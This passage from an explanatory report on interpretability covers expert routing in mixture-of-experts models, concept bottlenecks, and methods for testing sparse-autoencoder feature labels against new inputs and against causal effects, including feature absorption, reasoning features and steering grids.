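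Espinosa Zarlenga grants that a user cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts, but replies that the same is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts. That isn't true of a model that passes on only yes-or-no values, because its concepts completely determine its predictions, including its mistakes, even though they may be a poor guide to the species. The leaky model is 26 points more accurate, so somebody who mainly wants the right species should prefer it, but somebody who has to explain why the model gave a particular answer may reasonably prefer the yes-or-no model.

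### Experts without subjects

Designers of mixture-of-experts language models call some parts "experts" without assigning them individual jobs. For each token, the router picks the few experts in a layer with the highest scores, and the model adds up their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores. Training rewards good next-token predictions, and often an even spread of work among the experts, but it doesn't assign chemistry to one expert and law to another. The word "expert" suggests this kind of division because human experts usually specialize in a subject.

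*The Illusion of Specialization* tested this on three models with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers grouped its 57 subjects into nine areas, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each area, they averaged the router's scores and listed the top experts in every layer. They compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 0 if the two lists share no experts and 1 if they are identical.

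The mean similarity was about 0.87 in all three models, which means that two subject areas typically share seven or eight of the eight experts on their lists. Two random lists of eight from a pool of 64 would share one expert on average, for a similarity of about 0.07. If the router sent each subject area to its own specialists, the similarity should have been low.

In every layer, the researchers also found a "standing committee" of one to five experts that ranked near the top in almost all areas. One committee of four received 70.5% of the router's total weight. In one model, suppressing the committee in a single layer reduced the share of questions the model answered correctly from 39% to between 3% and 12% for the three layers the researchers highlight. They acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with suppressing other experts that were used as heavily. Suppressing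 any experts used that heavily might have caused similar damage.

### Reading the router at the last token

The similarity of 0.87 may partly reflect where the researchers measured the router's scores. Unless they state otherwise, they recorded them at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, for instance with "Answer:". If these prompts did, the scores come from a point where the next step was always to choose a letter. The model's activity at that point still reflects the earlier words, so the subject could affect the routing. But chemistry and law might share most of their top experts there even if the router had sent "benzene" and "plaintiff" to different experts a few words earlier.

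The paper's examples of individual tokens make this more plausible. The committees regularly handled question marks and words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the" in several subject areas. Chemical symbols, biomedical identifiers and financial jargon went to many different experts depending on the context. The top experts would therefore probably overlap less at technical words than at the end of a question. But if each subject had its own specialist, the technical terms would have gone consistently to particular experts, and they did not.

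The researchers repeated their search for committees in one model, using 1,000 passages of web text in ten languages. They again found small committees, which received between 12% and 66% of the router's weight. So a few experts can dominate even when the input is not multiple-choice questions. This does not settle whether subjects share experts, because the researchers grouped the passages by language and reported no Jaccard similarity for them.

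The committees themselves also changed. For 14 layers, the paper lists the members for both exam questions and web text. The two committees share one expert in eight of these layers and none in the other six. Chance would produce only about one shared expert across all 14 layers, so part of the core seems stable. But most of the experts that dominate on web text do not dominate on exam questions, which makes "standing" a doubtful name for the committees.

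Researchers could test how much the last token matters by recording the router's scores at every token of ordinary prose from the nine areas and comparing the lists again. *RouterInterp* reports a similar test on ordinary text that also found few signs of subject specialists, so the evidence against them comes from more than exam questions.

### Specialists that averages miss

Even a similarity of 1.0 would not show that experts lack specialities. Suppose one expert responds only to chemical formulas, which make up 1% of the tokens in chemistry texts. Its average score over all chemistry tokens will be tiny, so it will never appear among the top eight. The lists for chemistry and law could then be identical even though the model contains a chemistry specialist.

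School subjects can also share many of their top experts if specialisation is on a smaller scale than a subject. An expert that closes brackets will be used heavily in every subject, and a single expert can contain some neurons for law and others for medicine. So the similarity of 0.87 does not conflict with the narrow operations reported in *The Expert Strikes Back* or the neuron-level specialisation reported in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*.

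The dispute is therefore largely about whether a speciality must be a school subject. If it must, the name "expert" is mostly wrong for the models researchers have tested.

The names that researchers give experts after training also need checking. *The Illusion of Specialization* suggests that the committee acts as a "reasoning controller", because words like "Suppose" activate its members. This is evidence of which inputs the committee responds to, not of whether it controls reasoning. Suppressing the committee lowered the model's accuracy, but it also left more than a third of the questions unanswered, compared with 3% before. A model that could still reason but had lost the ability to produce an answer in the right format would show the same pattern.

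### What training on intermediate outputs buys

The units of a concept bottleneck model detect their concepts well because training penalises them for errors. On the bird photographs, the models that Almudévar and colleagues tested got about 96% of the attributes right. The modules that Subramanian and colleagues trained only on final answers had no such penalty, and neither do the experts in a language model.

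Subramanian and colleagues also tried intermediate targets in a network that answers questions about written passages. They measured how far each module's output was from the words that people had marked as correct, where lower is better. Training some modules directly on the numbers and dates they should find reduced this error from 11.2 to 6.5. Most modules improved, including `find` and `filter`, which had received no such direct training. The score for the final answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

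The benefit also depended on having a module for every step, and leaving one module out can make another's name false. To find the longest touchdown in a report of an American football game, the program calls `find[touchdown]` and then another module that picks the largest number. When the researchers removed the modules for sorting and comparing, `find` had to pick out the longest touchdown by itself, and the error rose to 8.4.

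More faithful modules sometimes help a network with new kinds of question. In one test, networks trained on questions about the maximum or "greater than" were tested on questions about the minimum or "less than". Training on intermediate outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. But in three similar tests with photographs, the more faithful networks did no better on new combinations of steps, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

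Training part of a network on an intermediate target makes the part's name more accurate only in the respect that the target measures. Training a unit to detect black wings supports the claim about its inputs, but does not ensure that the rest of the model uses the unit as information about black wings. This is why supplying the true values could worsen the predictions of some of the models that Parisini and colleagues tested. The extra training term that Espinosa Zarlenga proposes addresses the claim about the unit's effects by training the model with corrected values.

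Training neurons for their effects can even teach them to detect their named concepts with some accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned 22 neurons in an ordinary network to bird concepts and never penalised them for failing to detect those concepts. During training, the neurons were sometimes overwritten with the true values, and the network then had to identify the species. After training, the neurons detected their concepts moderately well without being overwritten. Given one photograph with the concept and one without, a neuron responded more strongly to the one with the concept about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

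### Why task accuracy is no evidence for the names

Task accuracy depends only on the final answers, and a network can give the same answers while dividing the work among its parts in many ways. Accuracy may be just as high when `find` does the filtering, or when a concept unit reveals the species, as when every part does its named job.

The less faithful version of a network can even be more accurate. The module network whose `count` had access to the picture had the highest accuracy of the six and the least faithful modules. Subramanian and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their text network when they added a module called `extract-answer`, which could take an answer straight from the passage and skip the other steps. The score for the final answers rose from 60.8 to 63.5, and the error in the modules' outputs rose from 6.9 to 9.5. A designer who compared only the final scores would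 have kept `extract-answer`, making the other modules' names less accurate.

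## Testing feature labels on new inputs

Designers of a concept bottleneck model can check a "black wings" unit against photographs in which people have marked black wings. An SAE feature has no marked examples, so an analyst must infer a label from the feature's behaviour and then test it on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

### How a language model writes and scores a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed both jobs to a language model. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label every neuron in the older model GPT-2. Their procedure, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) outline in the course notes *Automated Interpretability*, has four steps:

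1. Run GPT-2 on a large collection of text and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 passages that activate the neuron strongly, with the activation of each token, and ask for a short label.
3. Show GPT-4 the label and some text without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
4. Score the label by how closely the predictions follow the real activations.

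For the sentence "Our dog chased a squirrel", the label "dogs" might lead to a prediction of 9 out of 10 for "dog" and 0 for every other word. If the neuron responds to "chased" instead, the label gets a low score.

OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly, and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Some neurons may have no good short label. Scores rose when the researchers asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and had it revise its labels based on how the neurons responded to them.

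Researchers now label SAE features in much the same way, but they often replace the prediction of activations (called simulation) with an easier task. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes three:

- In *detection*, a language model reads the label and several passages, and decides which passages activate the feature.
- In *fuzzing*, the passages have marks around certain tokens, and the model decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.
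- In *surprisal* scoring, a good label is one that makes activating passages easier for a language model to predict, and does so more than for other passages.

Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that the variance in such scores comes mainly from choices made in setting up the procedure, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

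A label can score well in fuzzing and badly in detection. Suppose a feature fires on the word "the", but only in contracts, and its label is "the word 'the'". In fuzzing, the model will correctly accept marks around "the" and reject marks around other words. In detection, it will predict that nearly every passage activates the feature, because nearly every English passage contains "the". Comparing the two scores can therefore reveal that a label names the right word but leaves out the context.

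A label can score well on detection even when its feature misses most of the passages the label describes. The invented "dogs" feature from the start of this report fires on 100 passages, 80 of them about dogs. It is silent on 9,900, of which 320 are about dogs. Suppose a model that recognises dog passages perfectly uses the label to predict whether the feature fires on a random sample from each group. It will be right on about 80% of the passages where the feature fires and 97% of those where it is silent. For yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of these two rates, or 0.88. But the feature misses four out of five dog passages, and its F1 is only 0.32.

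The misses barely lower the score because dog passages are rare among the passages on which the feature does not activate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard, under which a neuron has to activate on every input that fits its label and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates.

### A label that is too broad

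Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, labels one feature of a Google model "lasting, enduring, eternal states". In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked at the passages that activate it most strongly. The passages varied, but the token with the highest activation was consistently "forever". The site labels another feature "energetic social activities and atmospheres", and the token with the highest activation is consistently "lively", whether the passage is about music, a place or a debate.

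The first label implies that the feature fires on "eternal" and "a lasting peace". Meng and colleagues report only the strongest token, so the feature may still respond weakly to such phrases. But the passages they describe support only the narrower label, "forever".

Detection would probably miss the problem. Passages that mention something eternal without using the word "forever" are rare, so a random sample of passages that don't activate the feature will contain few of them. A model would sort the sample about equally well with either label.

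Meng and colleagues found these cases while testing another way of writing labels. They add a feature's direction to the activity of a specially trained language model, which then describes the feature without seeing any passages. It called the first feature "forever". However, the researchers trained the model on Neuronpedia's labels and scored it by how often it agreed with them. Its best version agreed on 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set. Somebody still has to test both labels on new text, even when they agree, because they may share a mistake.

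### Feature absorption

It is easy to suspect that a feature is broad when its label contains three adjectives. A feature can also fail to activate on a case that its label plainly covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using first letters, because a word's first letter is not in dispute.

In one SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B, a feature fires on most tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 for the label "starts with S". But it does not fire on "short". A different feature that fires on variants of "short" is active instead. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

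It happens because training rewards an SAE for rebuilding the model's activity with few active features. The activity for "short" contains a direction for the word and a direction for starting with S. The SAE can rebuild both in two ways:

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| The S feature fires on | Every S token | Every S token except "short" |
| The "short" feature writes | The "short" direction | The "short" direction and the S direction |
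| Features active on "short" | 2 | 1 |

Both ways rebuild the activity perfectly, but absorption uses one fewer feature. The same is true whenever one concept always comes with another, as "short" always comes with "starts with S".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause on artificial data made from four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. They then made the second direction occur only with the first. The first feature no longer fired when the second direction was present, and the second feature output both directions. The other two features remained accurate.

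Researchers checked that the "short" feature in Gemma had taken over representing the word's first letter. Ablating it impaired the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other feature did. After they removed the S direction from the feature's output, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

To measure how common absorption is, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the letter directly from the model's activity. A token counts as absorbed if the probe gets its letter right, the letter's own features are all inactive, and one other feature that writes the letter's direction has by far the largest effect when ablated. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe gets right. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including hundreds that other researchers had published. They think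 this rate is too low because it leaves out tokens on which several features share the letter's direction.

The word "short", like the missing dog passages, will never appear among the S feature's top-activating contexts. An accurate label would have to include the exceptions, as in Grindrod's example of a feature for women's names other than "Lily".

### Twenty-six letters in 36 autoencoders

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, asked how closely any single feature matches a letter. They ran Gemma-2-2B on the 168,964 tokens in its vocabulary that consist only of English letters, and examined 36 SAEs. With 26 letters, this gave 936 SAE-letter pairs.

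For each pair, they took the features that fired on at least 70% of the letter's tokens and picked the one that fired on the fewest tokens overall. They counted a match if at least 70% of the tokens it fired on started with the letter. Even by this loose standard, only 5% of the pairs matched, and no feature matched a letter exactly. Picking the feature with the highest F1 for the letter also matched 5% of the pairs.

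In 55% of the pairs, the feature fired on almost all of the letter's tokens and did not cover any other letter, but it also fired on far too many other tokens. It typically fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has, so only about a third of the tokens it fired on started with the letter. One feature for B also fires on `getBean` and `listBox`, in which B starts the second word. Across the alphabet, these features fired on 25% to 90% of the tokens that have the letter in second place but not first, compared with 3% to 27% of the tokens that have it in neither place. Zhang and colleagues say the features respond roughly to "the letter near the start".

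A probe identified first letters from the same activity with 95.8% accuracy, so the activity contained that information. The mismatch comes from how the SAEs divide the activity into features.

Automatic labels did not capture the features either. Zhang and colleagues showed the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 some tokens that activate a feature and some that don't, and asked for a rule to tell them apart. The rule for the B feature scored 0.93 on a sample of new tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample contained a fixed number of activating tokens and a fixed number of non-activating ones, so the many non-activating tokens that wrongly fit the rule hardly affected the score. The AUC of 0.88 for "dogs" was misleading for the same reason. When the researchers picked features at random, 79% got a rule, but only 26% passed a test on new tokens.

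The 5% is not a reliable estimate for labels in general, because it comes from one layer of one small model, and a first letter is an unusual thing to look for in a system that mostly predicts words. Features for subjects such as dogs may match their labels better. But first letters are the easiest case to check, and an analyst who had read only the strongest examples could still easily have labelled many of these features "starts with B" or "starts with S".

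Switching to a different SAE mostly replaces one kind of error with another. Some SAEs keep a fixed number of features active on each token. In the largest of these, absorption affected 22% to 32% of the tokens whose letter the probe got right when 20 to 40 features were active, and at most 2.4% when 160 or more were. But in the one with 640 active features, a letter's main feature fired on at least half of the tokens of about nine different letters. Dictionary size matters too. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared nine sizes and found that the F1 of a letter's best feature can fall and then rise again as the dictionary grows. An analyst who moves a label from one SAE to another therefore has to test it again, even if both SAEs describe the same model.

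### Features labelled "reasoning"

Unlike first letters, many of the labels that people care about most have no exact definition. Several research groups, for example, have reported SAE features for reasoning. They typically look for features that are much more active on text in which a model works through a problem step by step than on ordinary text. But step-by-step text also contains many more phrases like "Wait" and "Let's consider", so a feature that fires on "Wait" would easily pass this test.

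Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested whether such features deserve their label. (They later published the study as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*) They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

1. It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
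2. It does not fire on other text merely because the text contains phrases that are common in reasoning.
3. It keeps firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words without changing the logic.

Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might favour the phrases. Suppose the activity on reasoning text has two parts. One is a cue, such as the direction for "wait", which is the same every time. The other depends on the particular piece of reasoning and is spread thinly over many directions. An SAE gives up some accuracy to keep its features' strengths low. If x is the true strength of the activity along one direction, and the directions are at right angles, the best strength z for the SAE to assign is

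z = max(0, x − λ/2)

where λ sets how heavily training penalises strength. (For negative x, the same rule applies with the signs reversed.) Every direction loses λ/2, and any direction weaker than that disappears.

If λ is 0.6 and the cue has a strength of 1, the SAE keeps 0.7 of it. Suppose the other part has the same total strength but is spread evenly over 100 directions. Each direction then has a strength of about 0.1, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. Almost all of these fall below 0.3 and vanish. Ma and colleagues prove that the surviving part shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. In this example, their bound implies that at most 0.3% of the other part's squared strength survives, compared with 49% of the cue's.

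The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If a model did have one, the formula would preserve it just as well as the direction for "wait". Ma and colleagues accept that their analysis is simplified and use it only to motivate their experiments.

### Putting "wait" into ordinary text

The experiments covered 22 combinations of a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning text. The six models came from Google's Gemma family, Meta's Llama family and DeepSeek. The two collections were worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and reasoned answers to questions on many subjects. The ordinary text came mostly from the web.

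For each configuration, Ma and colleagues chose as candidates the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d, a measure of effect size. To calculate it, they recorded each feature's highest activation in every passage, subtracted its average on ordinary text from its average on reasoning text, and divided by the typical spread within each group. If the averages are 5 and 3 and the spread is 2, d is 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Across the 14 configurations in the main paper, the candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so they did separate the two kinds of text.

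The researchers then found the tokens that most strongly activated each candidate feature and inserted a few into ordinary text. In some versions they added three tokens at the start, scattered them through the passage or replaced random words with them. In others they inserted phrases of two or three tokens, or included the words that usually come before the token. They measured how much the feature's activation rose, again using Cohen's d, and classified the feature by the version with the largest effect.

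In each configuration, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features became significantly more active. These features at least partly fail the second criterion, because a few words activate them without any reasoning.

The range includes small effects, however. Counting only large effects lowers it to between 23% and 66% in the 14 main configurations. Taking the largest effect from several versions also makes it easier for a feature to fail. The test compares a feature's activation before and after words are inserted into the same ordinary text, so a feature can fail even if the added words raise its activation to only a fraction of the level it reaches on real reasoning. For a feature with a small effect, the inserted words may explain only part of its response.

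### Counterexamples for the remaining candidates

The features that did not respond to inserted tokens might have been tracking reasoning or responding to longer patterns. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of them from each of the 14 main configurations, 248 in total, and had the language model Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples.

Gemini received the feature's strongest tokens and some reasoning passages marked with the feature's activation on each token, and proposed what the feature might be detecting. It then wrote texts that fitted the proposed pattern but contained no reasoning. Each counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning passages. Gemini also paraphrased those passages, keeping their logic, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below a tenth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten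 rounds and could stop early once it had three false positives and three false negatives.

One false positive in the paper is a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins "Okay, the biggest issue". The false negative beside it is the start of a mathematical argument about a rational number. Many features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given".

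None of the 248 features met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Gemini also made the final classification, labeling 236 of them with high confidence as responding to something other than reasoning. In a small additional trial, steering with three of the top candidates left scores on two sets of test questions the same or lower.

### How much the failures prove

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are strict. A feature that responds both to "Let's break down" and to the reasoning that follows would fail, even though the label "reasoning" would be partly right. A few counterexamples also show that a label has exceptions, but not how common they are. Gemini could probably find three passages about dogs that don't activate a good "dogs" feature, particularly if absorption has stopped it from responding to a breed or two. It would help to know how many features with uncontroversial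 labels would pass the same test.

Counterexamples are also harder to identify for "reasoning" than for "starts with S". Someone who complains about a coffee machine and decides that noise is its worst fault has arguably reasoned a little. If so, the feature's firing on that complaint fits the label.

A model could also reason without having a single feature for it. Ma and colleagues note that information about reasoning may be spread over many features, or stored in a form that no single direction captures. In that case, their results would be evidence against the label "reasoning" for each feature they tested, but wouldn't show whether the model reasons. Their ranking also favours features that respond to anything common in reasoning text, so a feature that responded to logical structure but not to stock phrases might not have made the top 100. The researchers also cut all the text into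 pieces of 64 tokens, which are too short to contain much of a long argument.

By McDermott's standard, the people who chose the label "reasoning" must show that it fits, and a difference in average activation does not show that. A researcher can still use a feature that responds to "Wait" to find step-by-step text, but should label the feature something like "phrases that introduce a step".

### A procedure for any label

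The same approach works for labels that have nothing to do with reasoning. An analyst who wants to test one can proceed as follows:

1. Write down what the label covers, and decide what activation will count as firing.
2. Look for inputs that fit the label but leave the feature silent.
3. Look for inputs that do not fit the label but set the feature off.
4. Estimate how common both kinds of failure are in ordinary text.
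5. Revise the label if necessary, and test the new one on new inputs.

The first step keeps the analyst from explaining away awkward results later. Ma and colleagues, for instance, fixed their thresholds at half and one tenth of the feature's maximum, which leaves the range between them for unclear cases.

Not every input is a useful test. These invented sentences could help to decide between the two labels for the "forever" feature:

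| Sentence | If it detects lasting states | If it detects the word "forever" |
|---|---|---|
| They vowed to love each other forever. | Fires | Fires |
| The treaty brought a lasting peace. | Fires | Silent |
| The bus took forever to arrive. | Silent | Fires |
| The bus arrived at noon. | Silent | Silent |

The first and last sentences, like one of the possible tests of `replaceChars`, would give the same result under either label, so only the middle two can show which is better. Most top-activating contexts resemble the first sentence, and most randomly chosen passages that don't activate the feature resemble the last.

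For the second step, synonyms, other languages and unusual spellings are worth trying. The most common specific cases, such as individual breeds for "dogs" or frequent words for "starts with S", are also worth trying because of absorption. A language model can write these inputs quickly, but a person should check that they fit the label.

For the third step, the analyst can put the tokens that activate the feature most into passages about other subjects. The input `@@@` is a similar test for `is_valid_email`, because it contains the @ sign but isn't a valid address. Passages that activate the feature moderately are also useful, because the feature's less typical uses tend to appear there.

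Deliberately searching for failures finds them but doesn't show how often they occur, so the fourth step needs ordinary text. The analyst can test every token in the vocabulary, as Zhang and colleagues did, but can't test every possible passage. The analyst can instead take a large random sample or, for a rare subject, estimate recall from passages collected separately. The acceptable failure rate depends on the use. A feature that misses "short" is good enough for a rough count of S words, but not for a filter that has to catch every one.

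The analyst wrote the revised label to fit the old inputs, so it needs to be tested on new ones. If nobody can find a counterexample, the label may be right, or nobody may have thought of the right input. The analyst should therefore publish the inputs already tested, so that other people can see which kinds are missing and try those.

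## Testing feature labels against what the feature causes

Two features that fire on exactly the same passages can have different effects, so tests on new inputs cannot show what a feature does. Researchers also have to change the feature and see how the output changes. A feature labelled "dogs" might turn out to have no effect, or mainly to make words like "leash" more likely.

### Swapping a neuron's value

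Jing Huang and colleagues ran both kinds of test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). GPT-4 had written labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, and roughly 1,700 of those labels had scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for predicting activations. Huang's team tested a random 300 of these. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the new phrases that fitted its label, and only 50% of the phrases it fired on fitted the label.

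To test what a neuron causes, the researchers swap its activations between prompts. The model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001, and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They record the neuron's activation on the first prompt, then run the second prompt with the neuron held at that value. If the model relies on this neuron to keep track of the year, it should answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the label "years" doesn't describe what the neuron does in this task.

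Huang and colleagues applied the test to neurons labelled for numbers, verbs, times and places, using tasks such as converting miles or naming a capital city. They swapped larger and larger groups of neurons, chosen by GPT-4's confidence that the neuron represented the concept, by how well the neuron's activation followed the concept's words, or at random. On most tasks, the neurons that GPT-4 had labelled changed the answers about as often as random neurons did. Neurons labelled for numbers changed the answers more often than random ones, but far less often than neurons chosen by their activation. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough.

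Swapping whole layers of neurons did change the answers, so the layers held the information and GPT-4's labels were little help in finding it. This was probably partly because the labels misdescribed which inputs activate the neurons, since choosing neurons directly by their activation worked much better. A failed swap is also weak evidence by itself, because the neuron might matter in an untested task.

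### Labels written from the output

If labels written from inputs describe effects badly, researchers can write them from the effects instead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. The first uses the calculation by which a language model chooses its next token. The model stores an output vector for every token and gives the highest scores to tokens whose vectors best match its final activity. The researchers put the feature's direction through the same calculation:

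score of token t = uₜ · N(d)

Here d is the feature's direction, N is the rescaling the model applies before its last step, and uₜ is the output vector of token t. A language model then writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. This takes almost no computation, but it leaves out what the layers in between do with the feature.

In the second method, the researchers run the model on 32 short random prompts, amplify the feature and list the tokens whose scores change most. This list also reflects the effects of later layers.

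They tested whether each label matched the feature's effect on the model's output by amplifying the feature and having the model continue prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two randomly chosen features, adjusting the strengths so that each feature changed the model's predictions by a similar amount. A second language model then picked which of the three sets of texts fitted the label, so guessing would score 33%.

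In the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. A feature that stayed silent on all ten sentences failed, so scores could fall well below 50%. These are the results for one group of SAE features in Gemma-2 2B:

| Evidence used to write the label | Passed the input test | Passed the output test |
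|---|---|---|
| Top-activating contexts | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Tokens that the direction favours | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Tokens that change when the feature is amplified | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| All three, given to one labeller | 66.6% | 64.9% |
| Three separate labels joined together | 57.7% | 66.9% |

Labels from contexts described inputs better, and labels from outputs described effects better, but only by six or seven points. The gap did not appear on similar features in Llama 3.1 8B, where labels from contexts passed the output test 71.8% of the time, about as often as labels from amplification (72.0%) and more often than labels from the direction alone (64.2%). Using both kinds of evidence helped more consistently than replacing one with the other.

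Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels agreed for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together, as with the feature that combines business competition with "war". The labels for the remaining 13% had no clear relation. For example, one feature fired on mentions of notable places and organisations, but the tokens it made more likely seemed to relate to self-reflection and purpose.

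Output labels can also help researchers find prompts for activating features that seem never to fire. For each of 1,850 features with no known activating text, the researchers tried about 1,600 prompts based on the tokens the feature made more or less likely. They activated 62% of the features in one group and 9% in another. In most successful cases, the prompt was only a start marker and a single token. This is unlike normal text, so the features may still play little part in ordinary use.

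Both output methods describe a feature by a list of tokens, but some features have effects that no list of tokens captures, such as keeping track of a word's position in a sentence.

### Features that detect and features that promote

Arad and colleagues found that few features scored high on both their input and output measures. In the first half of Gemma-2's layers, features typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was the reverse. This makes sense for a model that has to recognise words before it can choose the next one. It also means that a label based on the contexts that activate a feature is more likely to be wrong about the feature's effects in late layers.

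The difference matters when picking features for steering by their input labels. When Arad and colleagues dropped features with output scores below 0.9, the average number of intended tokens in a steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The comparison is a little circular, though, because the output score and the measure of success both count tokens that the feature's direction favours.

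They also used AxBench, a public benchmark for steering methods. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the SAE score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Their headline claim of a two- to threefold improvement is relative to AxBench's own SAE scores, which are lower than their unfiltered ones, so selecting features accounts for only part of the improvement. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

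Later work also found that the choice of feature matters. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour does not give the best steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs with well-chosen and well-labelled features can match LoRA, a method that retrains a model by adding a small set of new weights. It also reports that the labels in this case have a causal relationship with the features. A label can therefore be right about a feature's effects, but someone has to check it against those effects.

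### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Features in Gemma-2's middle layers scored low on both inputs and outputs. They may still do something useful that a list of tokens does not show. Liu and Deng look for such roles in the model's weights, without running text through the model.

Part of the method concerns attention, which a model uses to move information between positions in a text. Each position has a query and a key, and it takes most of its information from positions whose keys match its query. Each layer has several attention heads that do this separately.

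Liu and Deng make four comparisons for every feature:

1. They compare the direction the feature reads with the tokens' input vectors, which shows which tokens tend to switch it on.
2. They compare the direction it writes with the tokens' output vectors, which shows which tokens it promotes.
3. They put the written direction through the next layer's query weights, which shows how the feature changes what its position looks for.
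4. They put the written direction through the next layer's key weights, which shows how it changes the attention its position receives from later ones.

Suppose a feature fires on "she" and causes the model to attend from that position to a woman's name earlier in the text. An analyst who read its top-activating contexts would label it "the word 'she'", and the tokens it promotes might look like a random list. The analyst would learn what the feature is for only from the third comparison.

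About 24% of the features in Gemma-2 2B and 26% in Gemma-2 9B promoted a coherent set of tokens, such as spellings and translations of "your". These shares depend on the researchers' cut-offs, which they based on the typical feature in one layer. The method also showed a shift from detecting to promoting across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Almost no features in the early layers promoted a coherent set of tokens, but more than half in the last layer did.

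They tested the predictions by ablation. In each of several layers, they took 100 features with coherent lists, removed each one, and measured how much the score of its top token changed. For comparison, they removed another feature of similar strength that fired at the same place but had no coherent list. Removing the feature with the coherent list caused the larger change in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The predictions about attention held up about as well. In at least 93% of pairs, removing a feature picked from the weights for its effect on queries changed the attention in the expected head more than removing a comparison feature did.

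These checks used the prompt that activates each feature most strongly, so they show the effects at their largest. The weights also show only a feature's direct effects, on the next layer's attention or on the final scores. A feature whose influence passes through several layers could appear to have no effect in all four comparisons.

### One feature at five strengths

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that features need different steering strengths to produce the same effect, and that the layout of neighbouring directions in the SAE partly predicts the strength each one needs. Yet analysts often check a label at only one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) compare this in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* to looking at a single cell of a grid whose columns are strengths and whose rows are a single feature, several features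 together, and a random direction.

They steer by adding to the model's activity at every token:

h′ = h + c · d/‖d‖

Here h is the activity, d is the feature's direction, ‖d‖ is the length of d, and c is the strength. A positive c amplifies the feature and a negative c suppresses it. Unlike ablation, suppression by this formula subtracts the same amount whether or not the feature is active, so it can push the activity well past the point where the feature is absent.

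The main example is a feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer" in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. The texts that activated it most often began with statements like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 12 answers to each question at each strength setting of the feature. If the label correctly described the feature's effects, suppressing the feature should reduce disclaimers, and amplifying it should produce more of them or at least not remove them.

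| Strength (c) | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers that the standard check calls broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Variety of words, compared with c = 0 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Intact answers | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Suppressing the feature had the effect its label predicts, but amplifying it also removed disclaimers. At +500, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher. When asked whether it was sentient, it described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection".

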